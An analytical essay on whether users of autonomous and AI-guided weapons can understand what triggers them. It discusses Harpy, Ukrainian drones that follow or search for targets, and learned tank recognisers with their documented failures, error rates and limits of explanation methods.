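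With Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon then gathers some of the information, checks it against the library and picks out the specific radar to strike. Sari considers this a modest delegation, because Harpy recognises its target by the feature that defines the category and strikes as soon as it has confirmed the match. In a weapon that recognises vehicles from learned visual features, the connection between those features and the target category is looser, and its error rates have to be assessed separately.

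According to Sari, the ICRC takes the opposing view. It holds that only people can make the judgements the law requires, so they must make them before activating the weapon, while they still have control. On this view, the attack begins at activation, and the user must assess every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC therefore proposes limits on targets, area and duration, because nobody could realistically make such an assessment without them.

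Sari thinks this position is unstable. If people must make every legal determination before launch, including one about an object that nobody has yet identified, no autonomous weapon could ever comply. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari would instead drop the claim that legal assessments can never be left to a machine, and ask whether a particular machine can perform its share of them well enough.

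The ICRC has a better answer than this suggests, at least for small areas. If the user has good grounds to believe that every object in the area that could match the profile is a lawful target, it makes little difference which one the weapon finds, because the check before launch covers them all. In the invented example, a commander might manage this for 50 square kilometres, where there is usually no false match, but could hardly claim it for 2,000, where there are probably several. For the larger area, Sari is right that something essential remains undone at launch, and the user is relying on the machine to do it.

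Proportionality is harder still. Sari argues that nobody can complete the assessment before the weapon has selected its target, because the expected civilian harm depends on where that target is and what surrounds it. He sees three ways to comply: the weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the judgement, software can make it, or the weapon can break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. He reports near-universal agreement that present AI cannot make the judgement. Breaking off requires a sensor that can detect civilians or civilian buildings, but Harpy as he describes it recognises a target by its radar emission alone, so it could not tell a radar beside a hospital from one in a field. Unless the user can rule out civilians near any possible target beforehand, the only remaining option is to involve a person, and Harpy does not provide the picture that person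 would need to make the judgement.

Harop's camera and data link let an operator call off an attack, but it is unsettled whether the law requires anyone to use them. The duty to take precautions includes cancelling an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Bruun and colleagues report that a number of states read this duty as requiring human judgement while the weapon is applying force. Germany has argued that humans need not exercise physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and lawfully. It has also argued that a weapon may deactivate itself.

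Sari's test depends on what is feasible. If a person could verify the target more reliably than the machine, the duty requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. But he allows full delegation to a capable machine when the military disadvantage of involving a person would far outweigh the added protection. On this reading, a commander with a working video link would need a strong military reason to let Harop search for targets by itself over a town. Over an empty desert, the human check would add little protection, so the commander could do without it more easily.

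## Drones in Ukraine that follow a target a person has picked

With many attack drones in Ukraine, a pilot finds a particular vehicle or building on a video screen and marks it, and AI then steers the drone into it. Engineers call this terminal guidance, or last-mile guidance. Harpy's crew, by contrast, chooses only a kind of target, and the weapon finds one itself. Critics who share Moyes's concerns have less reason to object to terminal guidance than to most AI in weapons, because a person picks the specific target, usually within a minute or two of impact.

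Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot steers through goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. They carry an explosive charge and destroy themselves on impact. Their weak point is the radio link. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer with an FPV team in the Donbas. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties, and hills and buildings often blocked the signal near the ground. Pilots who expected to lose contact sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. A jammed drone without AI flies on unguided or crashes, so removing the AI would not keep a person in control until impact.

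### How the lock works

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on the video feed, with an enlarged view in the corner of the screen. After visually confirming the target, the pilot locks onto it, and the software flies the drone to the selected point. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections, such as aiming for a tank's thinner armour. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues without the pilot.

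The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One program then tracked the truck through the video while another flew the drone. A neural network, a program built by machine learning, kept redrawing the truck's outline.

A simple tracker stores a picture of the marked patch. In each new frame, it looks near the patch's last position for the closest match, and the flight program steers the drone towards that match. The tracker must also update the stored picture, because the truck looks larger and shows different sides as the drone approaches. None of this requires the software to recognise the object as a truck.

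The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in warehouses, and jamming had stopped two ordinary drones sent to attack the team. A pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone made by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa's navigator checked the building against a digital map, and Lipa handed control to the drone. The Bumblebee lost its link during the descent but still hit the building. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any soldiers.

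### How much guidance improves hit rates

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a unit often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The drone counts follow from the success rates, because if each drone hits with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones per hit on average, which is about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS also puts the improvement at three to four times, although the midpoints of its ranges imply five. It drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so the figures are better read as informed estimates than as trial results.

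The baseline hit rate without guidance is uncertain too. CSIS puts it at 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Jajcay recorded hits on 43% of his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025, or 20–30% if he included missions the team declined to fly. He doesn't say how many sorties there were, and most were against targets that another weapon had already struck.

In his breakdown, enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 of every 100 sorties, and 43 of the other 69 (62%) hit their target. If terminal guidance had kept every jammed drone flying, and those drones had then done as well as the others, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to roughly 62%. Reaching 70–80% would also require fewer pilot errors. Guidance could plausibly reduce these, because the video can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit by hand. But guidance cannot help a drone that loses its link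 before the pilot has found a target to mark, and it cannot prevent warheads from failing to explode, which happened on about 10% of Jajcay's sorties.

Manufacturers and officials have offered similar numbers. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claims a direct-hit rate of more than 70%, according to DroneXL (2026), and The Christian Science Monitor reports that a Ukrainian official predicted in July 2024 that AI-operated drones would reach around 80%. Neither a sales claim nor a forecast adds much evidence. A captain in the brigade that flew the Bumblebee at Borysivka, and other technicians, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This may be compatible with the higher hit rates, since the software may be less accurate than a good pilot with a clear picture but is better than a pilot with no picture.

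The most recent evidence is a range test that Ukraine's defence ministry ran with Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, in September 2026. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly 2 km, acquire the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it at least twice.

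This shows that several products work against a moving vehicle, but three attempts are too few to establish how often they hit. A module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has a 78% chance. If all seven hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about 6% of such tests, so the modules were probably better than that on average. The ministry does not mention jamming. It also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but this count would rise with the number of guided drones even if each performed no better. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian manufacturer, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025.

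None of these accounts describes a test of guided and unguided drones against the same targets under the same jamming. There is good reason to think guidance raises hit rates, but how much it raises them is much less certain.

Even a moderate improvement could matter to civilians. At Jajcay's hit rate of 43%, 1.3 drones fail for every one that hits, compared with 0.6 at 62%, so fewer armed drones would crash in places nobody chose. However, these hit rates don't show where the failed drones land. A drone that falls in an empty field counts as a failure, and so does one that hits a van that its software mistook for the target.

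### What the pilot knows when the link goes

When the pilot locks the drone onto a target, they know which object it is meant to strike and can see what is around it, unlike Harpy's users, who know neither. The pilot has already done what Sari calls individuation, and their information only has to stay accurate for the short flight to the target. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 metres in 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72 seconds. The range of NORDA's Underdog module had increased from 400 to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025.

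At the longer range, the pilot loses some knowledge of the target as well as time. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a five-metre vehicle seen from the side spans about 21 pixels at 400 metres but only four at 2,000. Enlarging the picture digitally adds no detail, and many FPV drones use analogue video with poor resolution. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays a pilot's account of hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank from about 20 km away. He credited AI guidance with making the hit possible, but guidance does not make the identification more certain.

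Once the pilot locks on, the tracker follows whatever looks most like the marked patch, close to where the patch last was. This is a small target profile of its own. If two similar vans pass each other, the tracker may jump to the wrong one. If a truck disappears behind trees, the drone might abort, dive at the last known position or lock on to a similar truck that emerges. The pilot needs to know which it will do. A pilot who knows that the lock can jump can avoid using it in traffic.

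In a demonstration NORDA gave The New York Times, a drone repeatedly locked on to an SUV and dived at it for half an hour, and the driver could not shake it off. The SUV was alone, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way, so the demonstration could not show how often the lock jumps from one vehicle to another. When the test pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the cursor briefly indicated that he could lock on to the van as well.

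The scene can also change. An ambulance may stop beside the truck, or the soldiers in it may try to surrender. The pilot can take back control while the link works, as NORDA's pilot did before each impact, but nobody can once it is jammed. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, so it would be odd to reject a drone because it cannot be recalled for about a minute, provided the pilot checked the surroundings before locking. This comparison does not cover a drone that loses its target and keeps looking for another, because the pilot has not checked the surroundings of whatever it finds.

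### From tracking to searching

Much of the AI on these drones is used to fly and navigate, not to choose targets. VGI-9 has a cruise control that keeps height, speed and direction constant through a jammed area. Ukraine's long-range drones compare their sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data, and follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can work out its position from landmarks such as crossroads, then turn back or fly on through the jamming.

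If people have set the target's location, a navigation error resembles a shell falling short, but if the drone looks for a target when it arrives, the error also shifts the area it searches. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that a drone flying 200 km by itself could have a system error and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Software can take on target selection gradually, beginning with suggestions. According to CSIS, ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on, detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from 1 km away. The Bumblebee also has software that highlights possible targets. The pilot may still choose the target, but automation bias becomes a danger because the pilot may trust the software's suggestions too much.

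Software that recognises types of object also makes it possible for a drone to lose the truck its pilot marked and attack another. The trigger is then any truck that the software can recognise. UNN's experts describe drones that reacquire a target automatically after losing contact. A user would need to know whether "reacquire" means finding the same object again or another of the same type.

Some software can search for a target without a person marking one first. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained programs to find a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot at the controls. Planners can study a stationary target in advance, but they know much less about which vehicles will be on a road when the drone arrives.

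Ukraine now uses Hornet, a fixed-wing drone linked to Schmidt's venture, along roads. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPVs and to 2026 for longer-range drones, when the latter began attacking Russian supply convoys. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of the drones towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they found them. It is unclear from his description whether a person approves each target.

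If nobody picks the target, Hornet in this use is an autonomous weapon system, and it resembles Harpy more than a drone following a marked truck. Its users would also find it harder to predict what it will strike than Harpy's users do, because civilians drive lorries but rarely operate air-defence radars.

Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U attack drone uses an onboard computer to fly and select targets autonomously. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* summarises an investigation of a strike near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Ukrainian commanders and experts who examined the wreckage, operators sent the drone to the general area and it chose its own target there, most likely some propane tanks. Recovered drones reportedly had no communication antennas, which would mean nobody could have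 approved the target in flight. But the commanders and experts inferred the choice of propane tanks from debris, and some of them belong to one side in the war.

These accounts suggest that the technology changed quickly. In March 2025, CSIS judged that autonomy, in the sense of pursuing a goal with little supervision in unpredictable conditions, was not yet present on the battlefield. By December, The New York Times reported that some weapons could identify targets without human involvement at the end of a flight, though no publicly known drone automated a whole mission.

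The pilot's role is unclear even in the September 2026 range test. The ministry wrote that each drone had to "detect and acquire" the vehicle. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) adds that the drone had to acquire it independently, and RBC-Ukraine's headline, *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль*, means "The drone itself finds and destroys the target". None of them explains whether a pilot marked the vehicle first. Marking it would hardly affect the score on a range with one vehicle, but it would matter a great deal in a town, where there are many vehicles.

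### When approval becomes a formality

The ministry insists that a human still decides whether to strike, and CSIS also found that people kept control of engagement decisions. Critics can object that this approval may be nominal. Roff and Moyes raised this concern in 2016, arguing that a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells them to is not in control.

The objection is weak when a pilot marks the target by hand, because there is nothing to approve until the pilot has found an object and put the cursor on it. But a requirement to understand the trigger cannot stop a pilot who wants to hit civilians. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV drone pilots, who can see what they are about to hit, strike clearly civilian targets so often that the practice has become known as a "human safari".

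Nominal approval is a more serious worry when the software proposes the target and the operator only confirms it. One operator can manage dozens of drones at once with Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. If 24 drones each proposed one target within ten minutes, the operator would have an average of 25 seconds per proposal to work out where the drone is, what it has found and who is nearby. The operator would have even less time if several proposals arrived together.

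Shorter training may add to the problem. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay puts the basic course for drone pilots at about five weeks. Much of the time saved would have been spent learning to fly, so the shorter training is mostly a benefit. But a soldier can learn to use the target lock in half an hour without ever seeing it switch to the wrong object, such as a parked car.

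The promise of a human decision also leaves unclear what the human decides. A person could choose a particular vehicle, or only send a drone to search a stretch of road. The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, hopes to hand more of the fighting to machines, including some that could one day make lethal decisions on their own.

Armed forces could run exercises to test whether operators actually assess targets before approving them. They could put buses, ambulances and friendly vehicles among the proposed targets and count how often operators reject them, much as the West Point experiment gave cadets wrong advice. The exercises would need realistic numbers of drones, poor video and time pressure, because operators with a minute to study one clear picture will probably catch mistakes they would miss in combat.

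## A tank recogniser built by machine learning

Some drones in Ukraine can now recognise types of vehicle. If a weapon strikes whatever its software recognises, its target profile comes from training rather than from a person writing it. In 2024, Article 36 told the UN Secretary-General that whether a learned profile of an enemy tank is acceptable depends on the rule that states agree, how the particular machine-learning method works, and what the method and its outputs mean for how the weapon operates. Besides the duty on users to understand their weapons, it suggested prohibiting any weapon that does not allow such an understanding.

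A tank recogniser built by machine learning is the hardest case for Moyes's requirement, because a user can know a lot about a weapon that uses one and still be unable to say what will trigger it. For example, a loitering munition with a camera or an imaging radar might search an area for tanks and dive at the first thing it recognises as one, with nobody confirming the match.

### How engineers make one

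Engineers collect thousands of images of tanks and other objects, and people label each one. The recogniser is usually a neural network, which turns the pixel values of an image into a score for each label through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and there can be millions of them. During training, a program feeds the network an image, compares the scores with the correct label, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise the score for that label. It goes through the training images many times. Engineers then test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training.

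For a new image, the finished network might produce a score of 0.93 for "tank" and 0.07 for everything else. The weapon's designers choose a threshold, say 0.9, above which the weapon may apply force. A higher threshold generally gives fewer false matches but more missed tanks.

The target profile is then every image with a tank score above 0.9. This is as exact as the landmine's 10 kg threshold, but nobody can work out from the recogniser's parameters which objects would score that high.

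The labels also shape the profile. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a data set that lists metal tanks and plastic tanks as separate types. If both had the same label, a plastic tank would count as a correct match. Images also may not show whose tank it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72. Nor may they show whether a tank is still used in combat. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at an army base in North Carolina in which an AI program searched satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The tank was presumably there for the exercise, but a tank outside a museum would look much the same from above.

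### Features, objects and error rates

A user might know which features of an image the network relies on, such as a gun barrel, a shadow or the texture of churned mud. The user might instead know which kinds of object the network identifies as tanks, perhaps including self-propelled guns and excavators. Or the user might know the error rate in stated conditions, for example that the network wrongly identifies 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks when they are seen from 45 degrees on farmland in summer.

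Someone who knows that a landmine responds to weight can work out which objects will set it off. Nobody can do this with a learned tank recogniser, because nobody knows in enough detail which features it responds to. Testers have to try objects to see which ones match, and they learn only about the ones they try.

Moyes requires users to understand which objects will trigger force. Not knowing which features the recogniser relies on is a problem because it leaves users not knowing which objects those are. If testers could identify the objects in some other way, much of his objection would disappear.

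Error rates are the easiest of the three to obtain, and manufacturers can quote them without knowing which features the network uses. They are easy to misread, because a network can score very well for reasons that have little to do with tanks.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

AI researchers have long told a story about a neural network that seemed to have learned to find tanks in photographs but had actually learned to tell what time of day the photographs were taken. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay investigating the story, concludes that it probably never happened. But researchers have documented a similar fault in networks trained on radar images of real military vehicles.

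Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied networks that recognise vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. The main test for such recognisers is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, that US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. Networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya blacked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground.

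This result alone does not prove that a network uses the ground when the vehicle is also in the image. A network given images of the vehicle with most of the background blacked out scored 98.5%, so the vehicle was also enough for a high score. Testing networks on vehicles in new surroundings gives stronger evidence. Shaya did this with ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models. He trained networks on two plain scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and tested them on three cluttered ones (a factory, a town and woodland). Guessing among the 40 models would score 2.5%.

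| What the network saw in training and testing | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, networks did better without the background than with it, which suggests that the background had been causing errors. But it explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy, which was still 64 points when Shaya removed the background. Some background also remained in the "vehicle" images. Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide, and a typical vehicle fitted in a box of about 45, so roughly two-thirds of the square was ground or shadow. The experiment does not show what caused the rest of the fall. The networks' task was also harder than telling tanks from everything else. Mistaking one model of car for another counted as an error, but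 would not matter to a weapon that targets tanks.

Training on more radar images did not fix the fault. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blacked out, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network, so it could extract more from the background. On whole images the two scored almost the same, so a buyer comparing their published scores would not have noticed this difference. Shaya tested only one such network with one training method, and another might do better.

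Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, propose a training method meant to remove the influence of the background, and report that it improves existing recognisers on MSTAR. MSTAR is a weak test of this method, because a recogniser can score well on it by using the background.

### New angles and misplaced confidence

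In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental recogniser that failed a test when conditions changed, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", Simpson said. He blamed the training data that the Air Force had supplied, and he did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs.

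The often-repeated story is only an anecdote. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Defense One gives no sample size. Shaya's second experiment varied only the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground, and trained every network on 230 images of each vehicle. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Over all combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same.

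Another of Shaya's results is more worrying for a weapon. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and of ten other types from only one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks recognised just 9% of images showing the ten types from the angle missing in their training, and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30 types. Networks trained without images of any type from that angle did better, recognising 22%. Shaya suspects that the first networks had learned to associate the angle itself with the 30 types they had seen from it.

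An army could easily create this fault by accident. It might train a recogniser on tanks filmed by its drones and civilian vehicles photographed from the roadside. If tanks were the only vehicles shown from above in training, the recogniser might mistake a tractor seen from above for a tank. Shaya proposes a simple precaution that a user could understand. The system usually has its sensor's angle, so it can compare that with the closest angle in the training images for each type of vehicle, and refer the image to a person if the gap is large.

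Changed conditions also cause trouble for infrared sensors. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared images from drones vary greatly with place, weather, altitude and time of day, even within one data set, which makes it hard to build a recogniser that works in all these conditions.

Simpson's 90% raises a separate problem. A tank score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability only if somebody has checked that nine in ten images with that score show tanks, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the check. The network also may not be able to answer "none of these". *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a paper on driverless cars, describes how a detector trained on a fixed list of objects may miss an unlisted object or give it a high score as a listed one. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would not exclude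 false matches that score 0.99.

Figures from working systems are scarcer and older. In 2026 Air Force Times reported that the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so the current system may be considerably better. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open.

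Matviyuk is talking about missed targets, which reduce an army's military advantage but don't in themselves endanger civilians. Someone deciding whether an attack is lawful needs to know about false matches, but a single accuracy figure combines them with missed targets.

### Why most matches can be wrong

A hypothetical recogniser performs better than any did in Shaya's new scenes, matching 95% of tanks and only 1% of other vehicles. If an army uses it against an armoured unit in an area with 20 tanks and 80 other vehicles, it will match on average 19 tanks (95% of 20) and 0.8 other vehicles (1% of 80), so about 96% of its matches will be tanks.

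The army then uses the same recogniser to look for two tanks among 998 other vehicles around a town. On average, 1.9 tanks and almost ten other vehicles match, so about 16% of the matches are tanks. A munition that dived at the first match it found would hit a vehicle that wasn't a tank about five times in six.

If the recogniser matches 95% of tanks and 1% of other vehicles, then among T tanks and N other vehicles, the share of matches that are tanks is 0.95T / (0.95T + 0.01N). T and N, and therefore this share, depend on where and when the commander uses the recogniser. For 96% of the matches around the town to be tanks, the recogniser would have to match no more than about one in 12,600 other vehicles.

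The usual accuracy figure does not show any of this. The recogniser correctly classifies 98.2% of all vehicles, tanks or not, against the armoured unit and 99.0% around the town. Its accuracy is slightly higher around the town, even though most of its matches there are wrong, because almost every vehicle there is an ordinary one that it correctly ignores.

The calculation assumes that the false match rate stays at 1%. But suppose that all the false matches in the original tests were excavators, which made up 1% of the other vehicles on the test range. If half of the 80 other vehicles near the armoured unit are excavators, 40 of them match, and the share of matches that are tanks drops from 96% to 32%. A user who knew only the error rate could not foresee this, so the error rate is a poor substitute for knowing which objects match. A user who knew that excavators match could look for them.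 The main question about the American approach is whether enough testing can make up for not having this knowledge.

### What explanation methods can show

Explainability is the extent to which a person can be told why a system produced a given output. Researchers have developed methods that estimate which parts of an image affected a network's score, and several have applied them to MSTAR.

Grad-CAM produces a coloured map in which the brightest areas are those that raised the score most. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing used it in 2018 on a network that was 97.6% accurate, and found that the network relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and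 the ground, and calculated each region's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. The three regions can be revealed in six orders, and the ground's contribution is the average change in the score when the ground is revealed, taken over all six. If that contribution is large, the network depends on something that does not determine whether a vehicle is a tank.

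These methods are worth using because they have exposed a real fault that the accuracy figures did not show, but their results are harder to interpret than they look. Shaya describes an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the ground cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it reached with the vehicle hidden. The drop suggests that the network relied heavily on the ground, but some of it may have occurred because the network had not been trained on images of vehicles surrounded by nothing. Any method that blanks out parts of an image has this difficulty.

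A map can also look right when the network is relying on the wrong feature. If the bright area covers the turret, the map shows where the network found useful information, but not whether it used the turret's shape, brightness or texture. Li and colleagues note that networks tend to rely on local texture rather than shape or outline. Such a network might mistake a metal silo with a similar texture for a tank, and a map of a correctly recognised tank would not reveal this risk.

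More fundamentally, each map explains the recogniser's response to only one image. A commander wants to know what else in the area would match, and explaining a thousand correct matches does not provide that. Engineers can use explanations to find a fault and reject a recogniser, or to decide which objects to test next (silos, in this case), but not to show that no fault remains. They also have to use the explanations before launch, because nobody will study a map while the munition dives.

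### Detecting unfamiliar images

If testers cannot try everything, perhaps the weapon could at least detect images unlike those it was trained on, and hold fire. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, but they do not entirely agree on what it should detect. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that some count only new kinds of object, while others also count familiar kinds in new conditions. For a tank recogniser trained in summer on military vehicles, a tractor would be a new kind of object, and a tank in snow would be a familiar kind in new conditions.

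Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested whether such a detector can identify the images that a network will get wrong. They work mostly for US Navy and Air Force research centres. They added heavy random noise to simulated radar images of ten MSTAR vehicles, trained 50 copies of a small network on them, and examined four copies closely. The network reduces each image to a list of 256 numbers before labelling it. The detector compares this list with those of the training images and flags the new image if even the nearest list is unusually far away. The researchers set the distance limit so that the detector would flag about 1% of images like those in training.

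The detector flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise. It was much less useful with real radar images of the same ten vehicles, taken from similar angles. It flagged 16–32% of these, depending on the network. The networks were more likely to have mislabelled the flagged images, but by the paper's figures the detector caught only 23–56% of the errors. On the network where it did worst, it caught about 59 of 254 errors and also flagged about 154 correctly labelled images.

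At a steeper angle, the detector flagged most of the images for all four networks, but the networks' accuracy ranged from 26% to 81%. The network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. This test used only 114 images, of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for whether a network still classifies accurately.

None of their radar images showed a type of vehicle missing from the training set, so the experiment did not test whether the detector would have flagged the tractor. Shaya's networks labelled most images of vehicles they had not seen from that angle as familiar types. This gives some reason to doubt that a detector would flag the tractor, though Shaya did not try one. A weapon that holds back from flagged images would probably make fewer mistakes than one that does not. But a user told that the weapon "knows when it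 is unsure" would be badly misinformed, because it would not flag many of its wrong matches.

### Sharkey's objection and the narrow setting

Sharkey described the general problem to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023. Engineers test a trained network on examples that it has not seen, but these usually come from the same domain as the training examples. A chess program, for example, is tested on new games of chess. A battlefield is not limited in this way, and Sharkey said it is "replete with unanticipated circumstances", possibly an infinite number of them, including tricks that the enemy invents.

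Sharkey gave the example of US marines in Afghanistan who caught a group of insurgents in an alleyway and raised their guns. When the marines noticed that the men were carrying a coffin, they lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let the men pass. Sharkey thought an autonomous weapon would probably have killed all the insurgents, and that if engineers trained it to spare people who carry coffins, all insurgents would start carrying them.

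The example is more about mercy towards people than recognising objects, but a similar problem arises with tanks. An opponent who learns what a recogniser responds to has good reason to make tanks look different, or other things look like tanks. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who testified beside Sharkey, added that a recogniser would need extremely specific training data, which either does not exist or is secret. More training examples help with vehicles and camouflage that have already been used, but the opponent can change both.

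Sharkey is right that no set of tests can cover every battlefield, but a commander can choose where to use the weapon. If reconnaissance has watched an enemy column on a desert road for an hour, and there is nothing else for 20 km, it hardly matters whether the recogniser would mistake a combine harvester for a tank. The commander needs to know how it classifies the things that are there or could plausibly arrive before the weapon stops searching. Moyes's 2019 paper for Article 36 suggested a similar rule for profiles that both civilian and military objects could match. States could prohibit the use of such profiles where the two are intermingled, or require users to make sure that civilians are effectively excluded.

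This is a good reply, but limiting the weapon to settings narrow enough to make it understandable may remove much of the reason for buying it. The recogniser contributes less in emptier areas, and in a desert that holds only enemy tanks a crude heat sensor would do. Armies want learned recognisers largely to find tanks among other vehicles, and it is most dangerous in mixed traffic for users not to know what the recogniser might mistake for a tank.

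If two lorries unexpectedly drove into the desert area, a heat sensor would match both. The recogniser in the example above would match 0.02 lorries on average, provided it still matched only 1% of lorries in the desert. So a recogniser can serve as a second safeguard behind the limits on area and time even if nobody fully understands it, but it is much harder to defend as the only safeguard.

Surprises are also still possible in a narrow setting. The recogniser scans the ground as well as the vehicles, and a burnt-out wreck or an odd group of rocks may score above the threshold. Friendly troops may have captured one of the tanks, or its crew may be trying to surrender. In those cases the weapon could correctly recognise a tank and still strike an unlawful target. The user has to rule these out by other means, as with Harpy and the hospital.

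### Judging the tank profile

Whether a recogniser passes Article 36's test depends first on how much understanding the rule requires. On the reading that fits Moyes's argument, users must know which of the objects likely to be present at the place and period of the attack will match the profile, and roughly how often. If users also had to know which features the network relies on, today's recognisers would fail and the rule would amount to a ban on learned profiles, which Moyes has not asked for. Knowing only an average error rate would be too weak a requirement, because almost any tested recogniser would pass, including the one that hits the wrong thing five times in six.

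The details of the method determine whether anyone can know what triggers force. A reviewer would want to see the terrain, seasons and angles of the training images, and the results for objects that resemble tanks, not just for tanks and cars. Shaya recommends that developers also report how a network scores on the background alone and on the vehicle alone, which takes two extra training runs. The network must also stay unchanged after testing. Moyes treats continued learning after launch as a separate ground for prohibition.

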